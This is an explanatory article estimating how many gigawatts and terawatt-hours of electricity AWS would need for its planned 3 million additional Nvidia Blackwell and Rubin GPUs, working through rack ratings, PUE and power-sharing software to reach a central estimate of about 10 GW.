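# How much power and data-center construction AWS needs for 3 million more Nvidia GPUs

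## What has AWS said it will install, and by when?

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, runs data centers around the world and rents out the computers inside them. In two announcements in 2026, AWS set out plans to add a combined total of more than 3 million Nvidia GPUs, the processors that do much of the world's AI work, by the end of 2028. AWS did not say in either announcement how much electricity these chips will use. Any estimate depends first on which chips AWS means and when it expects to switch them on.

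A GPU (graphics processing unit) was originally a chip for drawing images on a screen. It performs thousands of simple calculations at once, and training or running an AI model takes enormous numbers of them. Nvidia's recent data-center GPUs each combine two or more pieces of silicon in a single package, which counts as one GPU. The largest models need many GPUs working together, so Nvidia also sells them built into racks, or cabinets of servers. Its NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs that work as one machine, along with ordinary processors (CPUs) and the networking between them. Putting all 3 million GPUs in racks of this size would take about 41,700 racks. The data center that houses the racks takes in high-voltage electricity, lowers the voltage and distributes the power to them. It also has to remove the heat that nearly all of this electricity becomes once the computers use it.

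That electricity can be measured as a rate, in gigawatts (GW), or as an amount, in terawatt-hours (TWh). A small electric heater draws about one kilowatt while it is on, so it uses about one kilowatt-hour if it runs for an hour. A gigawatt is a million of these heaters running at once, and a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours. A constant load of one gigawatt uses 8.76 TWh over a year of 8,760 hours. If a home uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year, which is close to the US average, that would cover about 876,000 homes. Engineers size power plants, lines and transformers in gigawatts because the equipment has to carry the highest load. Fuel use and most of the electricity bill depend on the number of terawatt-hours used.

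### The announcements in order

In its first plan, announced in March 2026 at Nvidia's annual conference, GTC, AWS said it would add more than 1 million Nvidia GPUs across its cloud regions worldwide, starting that year and including the Blackwell and Rubin families of chips (AWS, 2026). AWS gave no end date. Within days, Ian Buck, Nvidia's vice president of hyperscale and high-performance computing, said the sales to AWS would start in 2026 and extend through 2027, as Reuters reported in *Nvidia to sell 1 million chips to Amazon by end of 2027* (2026).

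Five months later, AWS tripled its plan. On 26 August, Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said on the company's quarterly earnings call that AWS was deploying another 2 million GPUs. Amazon said the deployment would take place in 2027–2028 and that it had expanded the plan because demand had exceeded its March expectations.

Amazon gave the two numbers separately, and journalists added them up. TweakTown had published the total by 27 August in *Amazon triples its NVIDIA AI GPU order to 3 million chips* (2026). In September, Amir (2026) put it at "more than 3 million additional chips before 2029" in a TechRadar headline for *1.58-million-staff Amazon will soon have more Nvidia GPUs than employees*.

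At AWS's annual re:Invent conference in Las Vegas on 1 December, chief executive Matt Garman said AWS had already built the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs and planned "to deploy 2 million more over the next two years" (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). On the same day, Buck (2026) repeated the 2 million figure in *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2* and gave the dates as 2027–2028. Neither Garman nor Buck mentioned the March plan.

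Garman was probably repeating the August figure, and some of the first million GPUs had probably not yet arrived. Read literally, his sentence could mean that the first million was already in place and only 2 million were still to come, but that is hard to reconcile with Nvidia telling Reuters in March that it expected to be selling the first million until the end of 2027.

### What "more than 3 million" covers

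In its August announcement, Amazon mentioned the March plan and described the 2 million GPUs as additional to it, so the two figures can be added. Only the March figure includes the words "more than", which makes the total of 3 million a minimum. AWS has not given a maximum.

In Amazon's August text, "additional" means on top of the million GPUs from March, while in Amir's headline it means on top of the GPUs AWS already owned, including older H100s and H200s. Both count new GPUs without subtracting retired ones. AWS has not said how many old GPUs it will retire over the same years, so its fleet could grow by less than the number it installs. Each retired GPU would also free some power for a new one.

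"By 2029" is less precise than the companies' own dates, which run to the end of 2028. That end date is firm only for the 2 million GPUs. For the first million, the only end date comes from Nvidia, and it is for sales rather than installation.

### Has AWS ordered the chips?

AWS and Amazon write that they "plan to deploy" the GPUs, and Kress said "deploying" on the call. Press reports have used stronger terms. TweakTown called the 3 million an order, and Axios, in *What we learned from Nvidia's big day* (2026), reported that Amazon would be buying the additional 2 million. The wording matters to anyone planning a power line because, unlike a purchase order, which normally commits the buyer, a deployment plan is something a company can delay or reduce without breaking a contract.

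There is decent evidence that AWS is buying the first million GPUs. Reuters described the arrangement as a deal to buy them and cited a named Nvidia executive for the sales dates. The companies did not disclose the terms, according to The American Bazaar, so outsiders don't know whether AWS can cancel or postpone. The August deal is even vaguer. A news report carried by Autobound said neither company shared financial terms, and guessed from the price of GPUs that the deal was worth tens of billions of dollars.

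In NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress told investors that "every major hyperscaler", meaning the largest cloud companies, had placed purchase orders for Vera Rubin, the system that pairs Rubin GPUs with Nvidia's new Vera CPUs. AWS is the largest cloud company, so it has almost certainly ordered some, but Kress did not name it there or give quantities. Kress also mentioned longer payment terms for certain customers whose large purchases ship over several quarters, without naming them. It is not public whether AWS has placed firm orders for all 3 million GPUs, and it would be unwise to assume it has for hardware due in 2028.

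### Delivery dates and operating dates

Nvidia and AWS give different dates for the same 2 million GPUs. Kress said that AWS was deploying them "starting this quarter through the second quarter of fiscal 2029". Nvidia's fiscal years end in January and are named for the year in which they end, so the second quarter of fiscal 2029 covers roughly May to July 2028. The corrected transcript has "second quarter"; "second half" would move the end of the schedule to as late as January 2029. The starting quarter, which was under way at the time of the call, ended on 25 October 2026, according to the results reprinted in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026).

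Nvidia's two-year period runs from about August 2026 to July 2028. AWS's is also two years but starts about five months later, running from January 2027 to December 2028. Neither company has explained the gap. Although Nvidia used the word "deploying", it was probably describing when it ships the chips, which is when it earns its revenue, while AWS was probably describing when the chips enter service. After delivery, AWS still has to install the racks, connect them to power and cooling, link them to each other and test them before customers can rent the chips.

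The launch of Vera Rubin gives a rough check on that reading. NVIDIA began production shipments in August 2026, and AWS opened the systems to customers on 1 December, according to Buck. General use on AWS therefore began about four months after the first production shipment to any customer. This is only one case, and a new product probably takes longer to bring into service than a familiar one, but a lag of four or five months would explain why the two calendars differ.

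Electricity demand depends on when AWS installs the GPUs, since they use no power until then. But the building and its grid connection have to be ready close to the delivery date, or expensive chips will sit idle.

Spread evenly over eight quarters, the 2 million GPUs come to 250,000 a quarter, or about 38 racks of 72 every day for two years. The delivery period for the million GPUs announced in March overlaps with this one. If both sets arrived at a steady pace over the periods Nvidia has given, about 1.5 million GPUs, half of the total, would reach AWS in 2027. Actual deliveries will be less even. Nvidia expected its sales to the largest cloud companies to speed up again from the last quarter of fiscal 2027 as the supply of Vera Rubin grew, which points to fewer chips in 2026 and more later.

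Nvidia may also deliver late. Kress expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least the end of fiscal 2028, in January 2028, and said that it limited the company's forecast of 70 percent growth for that year. In November Kress, who had also become interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned, raised the forecast to 75 percent (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). The forecast covers all of Nvidia's customers and does not guarantee any of them a delivery date.

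### Which chips are in the count

Amazon did not say which GPU generations make up the 2 million in its August announcement. TweakTown listed Blackwell Ultra, Rubin and Rubin Ultra. AWS already rents out the first two, Blackwell Ultra in its GB300 systems and Rubin in the new P7 systems that Garman presented in December. Rubin Ultra is the next generation.

Under the August plan, AWS and Nvidia also intend to build "AI factories", data centers designed for AI work, for the US government. These would hold 100,000 GPUs for federal and national-security work at Impact Level 6 and above. Impact Level 6 is the US Defense Department's category for cloud systems that hold information classified up to Secret. Amazon does not make clear whether these 100,000 GPUs are included in the 2 million or are additional. If they are additional, the total rises by about 3 percent, which is small next to the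 other unknowns. They may have more effect on where AWS builds, because it cannot put classified work in just any building with spare power.

AWS did not say whether its first million GPUs include smaller cards. In the same March announcement, it promised a new service based on the RTX PRO 4500 Blackwell Server Edition, a GPU for jobs such as data analysis, video and graphics, and described another service that runs on the larger RTX PRO 6000. Both cards belong to the Blackwell family, so they would fit AWS's description of the first million, but they use less power than the GPUs in an NVL72 rack. The uncertainty mostly concerns the March plan, since the three generations that TweakTown listed for August leave these cards out. Even if they made up a fifth of the first million, they would be less than 7 percent of the whole, so an estimate that treats every GPU as a large one will be somewhat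 high, though probably not badly wrong.

The 3 million figure excludes other hardware that will share the buildings. The March deal includes Nvidia's Spectrum networking chips and chips based on technology that Nvidia licensed from Groq, a designer of AI processors, according to The American Bazaar. The August plan adds Vera CPUs, which Nvidia said would come both paired with Rubin GPUs and on their own. The count also excludes Amazon's own Trainium AI chips.

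### What AWS has not disclosed

AWS has not said how many of the GPUs will come from each of the three generations. This is probably the most important missing figure for estimating power, because the generations differ in how much electricity each GPU needs. AWS also has not said how many GPUs will go into full racks and how many into smaller servers. It offers Rubin in both forms. Buck describes large P7 systems built on the NVL72 rack and separate P7 instances for medium-sized and large models.

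AWS also has not listed the countries or campuses where it will install the GPUs. It referred in March to its regions around the world and in August to its "global infrastructure", so some of the load will fall outside the United States.

There is also no figure for power. On the same August call, Kress gave only the number of GPUs for AWS, but gave power figures for other companies. Kress put OpenAI's existing and planned commitments at about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia computing, and expected smaller specialist cloud companies to reach 8 gigawatts of installed capacity by the end of the year.

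## How much power does one GPU need once the whole data center is counted?

A Rubin GPU, the newest type that AWS rents out, can draw up to 2.3 kilowatts (kW) by itself. AWS has to reserve about 4 kW for each one at its highest power setting, or about 3.3 kW at a more efficient setting, because the rest of the rack, the network and the cooling also need power. For a Blackwell Ultra GPU, from the previous generation, it has to reserve roughly 2.4 to 2.6 kW. The GPUs usually draw less power than is reserved for them, and how much less is the hardest part to estimate.

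### From the chip to the rack

Chip makers rate a processor by its thermal design power (TDP), the most heat, and so roughly the most power, that they design it to sustain. Early reports disagreed about the TDP of Nvidia's Rubin GPU. The investment bank KeyBanc said that Nvidia had raised it from 1.8 to 2.3 kW to stay ahead of a rival chip from AMD, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*. In *Vera Rubin*, Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, attributed the two numbers more simply to two default settings of the same chip. The 2.3 kW setting, MaxP, gives the most speed, and the 1.8 kW setting, MaxQ, gives the most work per watt. Operators can select either setting, or any other limit up to 2.3 kW, in software.

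GPUs account for most of a rack's power. In a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, each board holds two GPUs and one Vera CPU and can draw about 4.8 kW, according to Chu and colleagues. At full power, the two GPUs use 4.6 kW, which leaves 0.2 kW for the CPU. The rack's 36 boards together can draw about 173 kW.

Nvidia rates the whole rack at 227 kW at MaxP, which leaves about 54 kW for everything else. That includes 36 switch chips that link the GPUs to each other, 144 network cards that connect the rack to the outside, and power lost as heat during conversion. Electricity enters the rack as alternating current at 415 to 480 volts, and a little is lost at each step down to 50 volts, then 12, then about 1 volt at the chip. The 54 kW is approximate because it comes from subtracting an analysts' figure from Nvidia's.

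Dividing 227 kW by 72 gives 3.15 kW per GPU, which is 37 percent more than the chip's own rating.

A rack at MaxQ probably draws about 190 kW, or 2.64 kW per GPU. Chu and colleagues wrote that moving to MaxP raises the rack's power by 20 percent, so 227 kW at MaxP implies about 189 kW at MaxQ. Starting from the chips gives nearly the same answer, since lowering 72 GPUs by 0.5 kW each takes 36 kW off the rack and leaves 191 kW. The estimate depends on the analysts' account of the two settings.

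AWS has not said which setting it will use. According to Chu and colleagues, several of the largest cloud companies and AI labs already run their GPUs below the maximum, partly to save electricity and partly because they are short of it. MaxP also increases speed by well under 20 percent, so a company with limited power gets more computing by running more GPUs at MaxQ.

### Does one GPU mean one package or one die?

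Dividing by 72 counts each package as one GPU, which Nvidia has not always done. A Rubin package contains two large pieces of silicon, called dies, that do the computing. In 2025 Nvidia announced that it would count dies instead of packages from Rubin onward. It named the new rack the NVL144, even though the rack held the same 72 packages as a Blackwell rack, and Blackwell packages also have two dies each. Nvidia returned to the name NVL72 at the CES trade show in January 2026, as Glenn Lockwood recorded in his notes on the chip. Nvidia called this a branding change in an editor's note on an older post.

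The name changes make older reports easy to misread. "NVL144" first meant 72 packages with two dies each, but it now refers to a planned rack with 144 packages. "NVL576" originally meant a single rack of 144 packages with four dies each, as heise online's *Kyber Rack* (2026) explained. It now means eight linked racks with 72 packages each.

AWS does not appear to have said whether it is counting packages or dies, but it almost certainly means packages. It announced both parts of its plan after Nvidia had gone back to counting each package as one GPU, and Nvidia now lists 72 Rubin GPUs in each NVL72 rack. If AWS were counting dies, 3 million GPUs would be 1.5 million packages and the plan would need half as much power. No other uncertainty about the hardware would change the estimate as much.

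### Blackwell Ultra and Rubin Ultra

The best power figures for a Blackwell Ultra NVL72 rack, which Nvidia sells as the GB300, come from the server maker Lenovo. Lenovo Press lists its version with a thermal design power (TDP) of 135 kW and a peak of up to 155 kW, depending on the workload. Divided among the rack's 72 GPUs, that is 1.88 kW each sustained and 2.15 kW at the peak. *NVIDIA’s 800V Power Rack to Debut as an Optional Configuration* (2026), from the market-research firm TrendForce, puts the rack at around 150 kW. Chu and colleagues give a range of 120 to 140 kW, which also covers the earlier GB200.

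Nvidia lists the power consumption of the DGX B300, a smaller Blackwell Ultra machine with eight GPUs, as 14.5 kW, or 1.81 kW per GPU. This is close to Lenovo's sustained figure, so the estimate changes little whether AWS installs its Blackwell Ultra GPUs in full racks or in eight-GPU servers.

Rubin Ultra is much harder to estimate because its design seems to have changed in mid-2026. The original plan put 144 packages, each with four dies, in a new, larger rack called Kyber. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said each rack would take 600 kW, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack expected to be 600kW*. By June 2026 TrendForce expected about 660 kW per rack, or 4.58 kW per package.

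Five days after TrendForce published its figure, *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Nvidia had dropped the four-die package over manufacturing concerns. A week later, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), citing SemiAnalysis, attributed the delay to problems with the large circuit board that connects the GPUs inside Kyber. Nvidia replied only that "Our roadmap is intact", without saying whether it meant the old roadmap or a new one.

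If these reports are right, Rubin Ultra GPUs delivered in 2027 will have two dies and will go into racks of 72, much like Rubin. This version appears to have no public power rating. Rubin's 3.15 kW per GPU is a more sensible starting point than half the old figure, 2.3 kW, because Nvidia has been raising the power of its packages with each generation. The true figure may well be higher than 3.15 kW.

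The current rack's power supply sets a rough upper limit on power per GPU. The Rubin design has four 110 kW power shelves, one of them a spare, so the other three can supply 330 kW, or 4.6 kW per GPU. Nvidia could fit larger shelves for Rubin Ultra, but that would mean redesigning part of a rack it is presumably reusing to save time.

Rubin Ultra may not matter much in the first half of the AWS plan. TrendForce forecast in *NVIDIA's AI Rack Transition Accelerates* that Rubin racks would make up the largest share of Nvidia's 2027 shipments and Rubin Ultra a relatively small share. Rubin Ultra could matter much more in 2028.

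### Networking, storage and cooling

The GPU racks also need data storage, as well as switches and optical cables to connect them. For example, Nvidia describes its full-size design, the Vera Rubin POD, as 40 racks with 1,152 GPUs in total. The GPUs fill 16 of those racks, and the other 24 hold CPUs, Groq chips, storage and network switches.

AWS may not copy this layout, and Nvidia's public description of the POD does not give the power of each rack. It is reasonable to assume that the network and storage the GPUs need will add 10 percent to the power of the GPU racks, though nobody has published that figure for AWS. The 10 percent excludes the Groq-based chips and standalone CPUs that AWS also plans to install, which would need additional power.

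The last things to count are cooling and electrical losses in the building. Data-center operators measure them with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total electricity use divided by the electricity used by its computing equipment. AWS reported a global average PUE of 1.14 for 2025, down from 1.15 in 2024. For every 100 kW of computing, an average AWS site used another 14 kW for cooling, transformers and other equipment.

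A Rubin GPU at MaxP needs 3.15 kW × 1.10 × 1.14 = 3.95 kW. The other results in the table use the same two multipliers.

| System | Rack power | Where the rack figure comes from | kW per GPU, rack only | kW per GPU, whole site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell Ultra NVL72, sustained | 135 kW | Server maker | 1.88 | 2.35 |
| Blackwell Ultra NVL72 | about 150 kW | Analysts | 2.08 | 2.61 |
| Rubin NVL72, MaxQ | about 190 kW | Worked out from Nvidia's and analysts' figures | 2.64 | 3.31 |
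| Rubin NVL72, MaxP | 227 kW | Nvidia | 3.15 | 3.95 |
| Rubin Ultra, four dies (reportedly dropped) | about 660 kW for 144 GPUs | Analysts | 4.58 | 5.75 |
| Rubin Ultra, two dies | No public rating | Assumed to match Rubin or exceed it | 3.15 or more | 3.95 or more |

AWS meters the computing equipment and the whole facility separately, calculates PUE from the two readings every minute and tracks it over periods of up to twelve months, according to its *Power Usage Effectiveness (PUE) Methodology* (2024). A yearly average suits an estimate of yearly electricity use, but the grid connection also has to be large enough for the hottest afternoons, when cooling uses the most power. At those times PUE is probably above 1.14, at least in warm places.

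New buildings should have a lower PUE than the average, which includes older, air-cooled sites. In December 2024 AWS expected its latest electrical and cooling designs to reach 1.08, and its best site had already recorded 1.04, according to Data Center Dynamics' *AWS global data centers achieved PUE of 1.15 in 2023* (2024). At 1.08, a Rubin GPU at MaxP would need 3.75 kW instead of 3.95, about 5 percent less. The choice between MaxP and MaxQ changes the power needed per GPU by roughly three times as much.

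### Comparing the estimate with published designs

Supermicro, which builds servers and the equipment around them, sells a complete Rubin installation in standard blocks. Its *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* puts 1,152 GPUs in each 5-megawatt "power envelope", or 4.34 kW per GPU, which is 10 percent above the 3.95 kW in the table.

Supermicro lists computing, networking, storage, power and cooling as parts of the package but does not break down the 5 MW. The 16 GPU racks would use 3.63 MW at Nvidia's full rating, leaving 1.37 MW for the rest. If the 5 MW covers the whole site and the PUE is 1.14, cooling and losses would use about 0.61 MW. The other 0.75 MW would cover networking, storage and any spare margin, and equals 21 percent of the power of the GPU racks. So the 10 percent allowance for networking and storage may be too low, or Supermicro may have rounded up to 5 MW to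 be safe.

A higher PUE would also close the gap. Nvidia has published an example budget for a 100 MW site in which 20 MW goes to facility overhead, which is a PUE of 1.25. With that value, the estimate for a Rubin GPU rises to 4.34 kW, the same as Supermicro's. The exact match is a coincidence, but it suggests that anyone planning a site for the worst case would end up a little above 4 kW per GPU.

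Nvidia's own design needs far less power per GPU. Nvidia says a 100 MW site can hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or one for every 2.5 kW. These would fill about 556 racks, which would need 126 MW before cooling if every rack drew its rated 227 kW. The design therefore works only if the racks never all run at full power at once. Nvidia relies on power-management software called MaxLPS to ensure this, and estimates that it allows up to 40 percent more GPUs on the same site. If the software adds the full 40 percent, the site could hold only about 28,600 GPUs without it, or one for every 3.5 kW, which is between the MaxQ and MaxP figures in the table.

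The gap between Supermicro's 4.34 kW and Nvidia's 2.5 kW therefore comes mostly from how they plan. Supermicro appears to reserve enough power for every rack to reach its maximum at once, while Nvidia expects the racks to share power.

### Power reserved and power used

A data center has to allocate power to each rack before switching it on, and operators usually allocate the rated maximum. But NVIDIA cautions that this rating, the thermal design power (TDP), is "not a prediction of observed workload power". Real use can be lower because GPUs wait for data from memory or other GPUs, pause while a training run saves its progress, and sometimes sit idle between jobs. Different racks also tend to reach their peaks at different times.

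Charlie Boyle, an Nvidia vice president, said in a March 2026 interview with SiliconANGLE that an average data center with a gigawatt of provisioned power was probably using only 600 megawatts of it (*Nvidia goes after AI factory efficiency with Vera Rubin’s power-first design*, 2026). Boyle gave no data and was promoting a product that recovers unused power, and so had some incentive to make the waste sound large. SiliconANGLE's video service was also a paid media partner of the event.

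The same 60 percent appears in Nvidia's example budget for a 100 MW site, but there it refers to the 60 MW left for AI work after losses. Nvidia subtracts 20 MW for facility overhead, 10 MW for losses in the racks, and 10 MW that the AI work cannot use because of failures, restarts and pauses to save progress. The site still draws the power for the overhead and rack losses from the grid, so on this breakdown it could draw 90 MW or more. Treating the 60 MW as the site's total draw would underestimate its electricity use by at least a third.

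Meter readings from working clusters would settle the question, but no outside group appears to have published any for a large Blackwell Ultra or Rubin installation. This may be partly because Rubin has been shipping only since August.

Nvidia's own tests are the nearest substitute. Nvidia compared how much power an operator would have to provision for two kinds of rack with and without MaxLPS, keeping the amount of AI work the same. MaxLPS cut provisioned power from 125 to 90 kW on the older GB200 rack running Kimi-K2.5, and from 136 to 101 kW on a Vera Rubin rack running DeepSeek-R1. The same supply could then serve 39 percent more GB200 racks or 35 percent more Rubin racks.

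Nvidia's starting figure of 125 kW for the GB200 is close to that rack's full rating, but its 136 kW for Rubin is only 60 percent of the 227 kW it gives elsewhere, and the company does not explain the difference. The Rubin rack may have needed at most 136 kW for this particular job. If so, a Rubin GPU running a model like DeepSeek-R1 would need only 1.9 kW of rack power, or about 2.4 kW with the network and cooling included. That would fit Boyle's remark quite well, but one unexplained number from the manufacturer is weak evidence for planning a power supply.

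The tests also covered only inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. Training usually keeps the GPUs busier, and Nvidia expects training workloads to leave less power unused. AWS rents its GPUs to customers who do both, and it cannot know years in advance how much of each they will do.

### How MaxLPS recovers unused power

With a fixed allocation, power that one rack leaves unused cannot go to another. MaxLPS gives a group of racks one shared power budget. Its control program, Dynamic Power Software, repeatedly measures the power use of each GPU and rack. It lowers the limits of those using less than they are allowed, raises others where there is more work to do, and checks that the group is still within its budget. In one of Nvidia's examples, fixed allocation leaves 170 kW out of 540 kW unused, and recovering it makes room for another rack.

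Nvidia advises operators to plan a new site for this from the start. They can also add it to an existing site that has unused power, after checking for enough cooling, network capacity and space. Any single rack may still draw its maximum power, so Nvidia tells operators to size the wiring and cooling near each rack for MaxP. They can size the water loop that serves the whole building for MaxQ and plan the total number of racks around what the software allows. AWS would therefore save on the grid connection and central equipment, but not on the wiring and cooling near each rack.

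The full 40 percent also depends on cooling the racks with water at 45°C. Water that warm can often release its heat to the outside air without chillers, which frees power for computing. This works better in Ireland than in Arizona, where Nvidia expects a site to need extra cooling for much of the year.

Nvidia calls the 40 percent a projection, and the control software was still a developer preview in August 2026. Tom's Hardware judged in *Nvidia touts benefits of its DSX MaxLPS site power management approach* (2026) that the computing speeds Nvidia quoted for the 40,000-GPU site were estimates too. The software responds to sudden power problems only on a best-effort basis, so the site still needs ordinary electrical protection. It is not public whether AWS will use MaxLPS or a similar system of its own. Until that is known, 3.3 to 4 kW per Rubin GPU is a safer range for sizing a site than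 2.5 kW.

Sharing power this way reduces each GPU's annual electricity use much less than it reduces the capacity each GPU needs. Most of the saving comes from using capacity that would otherwise sit idle, so the site holds more GPUs and runs closer to its limit for more of the day. A plan based on 2.5 kW per GPU should therefore assume a higher load factor (average use as a share of the maximum) than one based on 4 kW.

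## How many gigawatts would 3 million GPUs take, and how much electricity in a year?

Running 3 million GPUs would take about 10 gigawatts (GW) of power capacity if a third of them are Blackwell Ultra and the rest are Rubin. Other plausible assumptions give totals from about 7 to 14 GW. Data centers rarely draw all the power they reserve, so this central case would use 54 to 72 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in a full year.

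### The central case

The calculation is the same for each generation of GPU, and adding the results gives the total for the fleet:

*power = number of GPUs × rack power per GPU × allowance for network and storage × PUE*

The last factor, PUE, covers cooling and electrical losses. The central case takes these inputs:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Number of GPUs | 3 million | AWS's plans; a minimum |
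| Generations | 1 million Blackwell Ultra, 2 million Rubin | Assumed |
| Rubin Ultra | Counted as Rubin | Assumed |
| Type of system | All in 72-GPU racks | Assumed |
| Blackwell Ultra rack | 135 kW (1.88 kW per GPU) | Lenovo's sustained figure |
| Rubin rack | 227 kW (3.15 kW per GPU) | Nvidia's rating at MaxP, the highest power setting |
| Network and storage | 10 percent of rack power | Assumed |
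| PUE | 1.14 | AWS's global average for 2025 |

The 3 million GPUs need 10.3 GW, of which the racks take 8.2 GW, network and storage 0.8 GW, and cooling and electrical losses 1.3 GW. One million of them are Blackwell Ultra GPUs, which at 1.88 kW each need 1.88 GW for the racks. Adding 10 percent for network and storage makes 2.06 GW, and multiplying by the PUE to account for cooling and electrical losses makes 2.35 GW. The 2 million Rubin GPUs need 6.31 GW for the racks, 6.94 GW with network and storage, and 7.91 GW with cooling and electrical losses.

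AWS would have to reserve this much capacity if it planned for every rack to reach its rated power at once. If it ran the Rubin GPUs at MaxQ, the more efficient setting, it would need 9.0 GW.

The split between generations is a guess. Some of the first million GPUs will probably be Rubin, and some of the next 2 million will probably be Blackwell Ultra. The central case assumes these roughly cancel out. Each 100,000 GPUs that turn out to be Rubin instead of Blackwell Ultra add 0.16 GW.

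The Blackwell Ultra rack figure is more certain. The server maker GIGABYTE lists its version at up to 140 kW in *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, and ServerSimply's *Inside Supermicro GB300 NVL72* gives 132 to 140 kW, citing a Supermicro brochure. Using 140 kW instead of 135 kW would add less than 0.1 GW to the total.

### A low and a high case

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell Ultra | 1 million | 1 million | 0.5 million |
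| Rubin | 2 million | 2 million | 1.5 million |
| Rubin Ultra with a higher rating | None | None | 1 million |
| Blackwell Ultra rack | 135 kW | 135 kW | 150 kW |
| Rubin power | 2.5 kW per GPU for the whole site | 227 kW per rack | 227 kW per rack |
| Rubin Ultra power | – | – | 4.58 kW per GPU in the rack |
| Network and storage | 10% for Blackwell Ultra; included for Rubin | 10% | 14% |
| PUE | 1.14 for Blackwell Ultra; 1.1 for Rubin | 1.14 | 1.2 |
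| **Total** | **7.4 GW** | **10.3 GW** | **14.2 GW** |

In the low case, AWS would share power among its Rubin racks with software like Nvidia's MaxLPS and reserve only 2.5 kW per GPU. Nvidia calls this an illustrative scenario for inference and says testing on Vera Rubin is still in progress. The assumed PUE of 1.1 is reasonable because it is between AWS's 2025 average and the 1.08 AWS expects from its newest designs.

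AWS might not get the full saving, because training usually leaves less power to share. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), Nvidia reported at the August conference that smoothing out a Rubin rack's power use cut its peak by 13 percent during language-model training. If AWS could reserve 13 percent less power for every Rubin rack, and network and cooling power fell in proportion, it would save about 1 GW, roughly a third of the saving the low case assumes.

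Nvidia's software could lower the total further because it also supports Blackwell Ultra racks. In Nvidia's test on the older GB200 rack, the software cut the power an operator had to reserve by 28 percent. The same cut for a million Blackwell Ultra GPUs would bring the low case down to 6.7 GW. But AWS is already installing Blackwell Ultra racks, and the software would save capacity only at sites with room for more of them.

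The high case depends mainly on Rubin Ultra. Its 4.58 kW per GPU matches both TrendForce's estimate for the larger Kyber rack and the most that today's Rubin rack could supply.

Even if Kyber slips to 2028, as reported, it could arrive in time for part of the AWS plan, which runs to the end of that year. But a million high-power Rubin Ultra GPUs would be a lot for AWS to install by then. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had also dropped a stopgap design after customers objected to it. This suggests that AWS will receive mostly ordinary Rubin GPUs, as in the central case.

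### Which assumptions matter most

Each row of the table below changes one assumption in the central case and leaves the others alone.

| Change | New total | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| AWS is counting dies, two to a package | 5.1 GW | −5.1 GW |
| Rubin racks share power, at 2.5 kW per GPU for the whole site | 7.4 GW | −2.9 GW |
| Rubin GPUs run at MaxQ | 9.0 GW | −1.3 GW |
| Half Blackwell Ultra, half Rubin | 9.5 GW | −0.8 GW |
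| PUE of 1.08 | 9.7 GW | −0.5 GW |
| 200,000 of the first million are smaller cards | 9.8 to 9.9 GW | −0.3 to −0.4 GW |
| Blackwell Ultra racks need 150 kW | 10.5 GW | +0.3 GW |
| The 100,000 GPUs for the US government are extra | 10.7 GW | +0.4 GW |
| PUE of 1.2 | 10.8 GW | +0.5 GW |
| Network and storage need 21 percent | 11.3 GW | +1.0 GW |
| All 3 million are Rubin | 11.9 GW | +1.6 GW |
| 1 million of the Rubin GPUs are high-power Rubin Ultra | 12.1 GW | +1.8 GW |

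Counting dies as GPUs would make the largest difference by far, but is the least likely change. Among the realistic changes, the largest saving comes from reserving less power for each Rubin GPU, which AWS can partly control. The largest increase comes from Rubin Ultra, whose design Nvidia controls.

Using some smaller cards would reduce the total power only slightly, even on generous assumptions. Nvidia rates two of its earlier cards for lighter work, the L4 and the L40S, at 72 and 350 watts, according to the exam guide *2.3 Power and Cooling Requirements*. Even if we double these ratings to cover servers and cooling, each card needs less than a third as much power as a Blackwell Ultra GPU. The newer cards AWS has announced may draw more, which would reduce the saving.

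None of these totals includes AWS's other AI hardware or subtracts the power it would free by retiring old GPUs.

### How the result compares with other estimates

Nobody appears to have published a power estimate for the AWS plan. Several rules of thumb for other fleets give a range of 6 to 15 GW for 3 million GPUs.

The best-known estimate comes from Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. In September 2025, OpenAI and Nvidia announced a plan for at least 10 GW of AI data centers (OpenAI, 2025). Huang told CNBC that 10 GW was equivalent to 4 to 5 million GPUs, as reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Taps Nvidia in $100B Compute Pact*. That works out to 2 to 2.5 kW per GPU, or 6 to 7.5 GW for 3 million.

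Huang's figure is lower mainly because it seems to describe older chips. According to TechRound, he also said that 4 to 5 million was the number of GPUs Nvidia expected to ship in 2025, when its main product was Blackwell. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure* (2025) reports that a Blackwell rack drew up to about 120 kW. Divided among 72 GPUs, with the same additions for network, storage and cooling, this comes to 2.1 kW each, which is within Huang's range.

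Huang was probably counting packages rather than dies when he gave the figure of 4 to 5 million GPUs. The chip analyst Ian Cutress pointed to figures showing that Nvidia's 2025 hardware would need 9 GW including overhead, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia and OpenAI team up on $100B deal*. Spread over 4 to 5 million packages, that is 1.8 to 2.25 kW each, which is consistent with Blackwell. If the 4 to 5 million were dies, each package would need about twice as much, which is too high. Still, Nvidia was counting dies for Rubin at the time, so Huang could have been doing the same. Ten gigawatts would then cover only 2 to 2.5 million packages, and the AWS plan would need 12 to 15 GW.

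Huang's rule works for Blackwell but is too low for Rubin running at full power. At 3.95 kW per GPU, the central case, 10 GW would power about 2.5 million Rubin GPUs.

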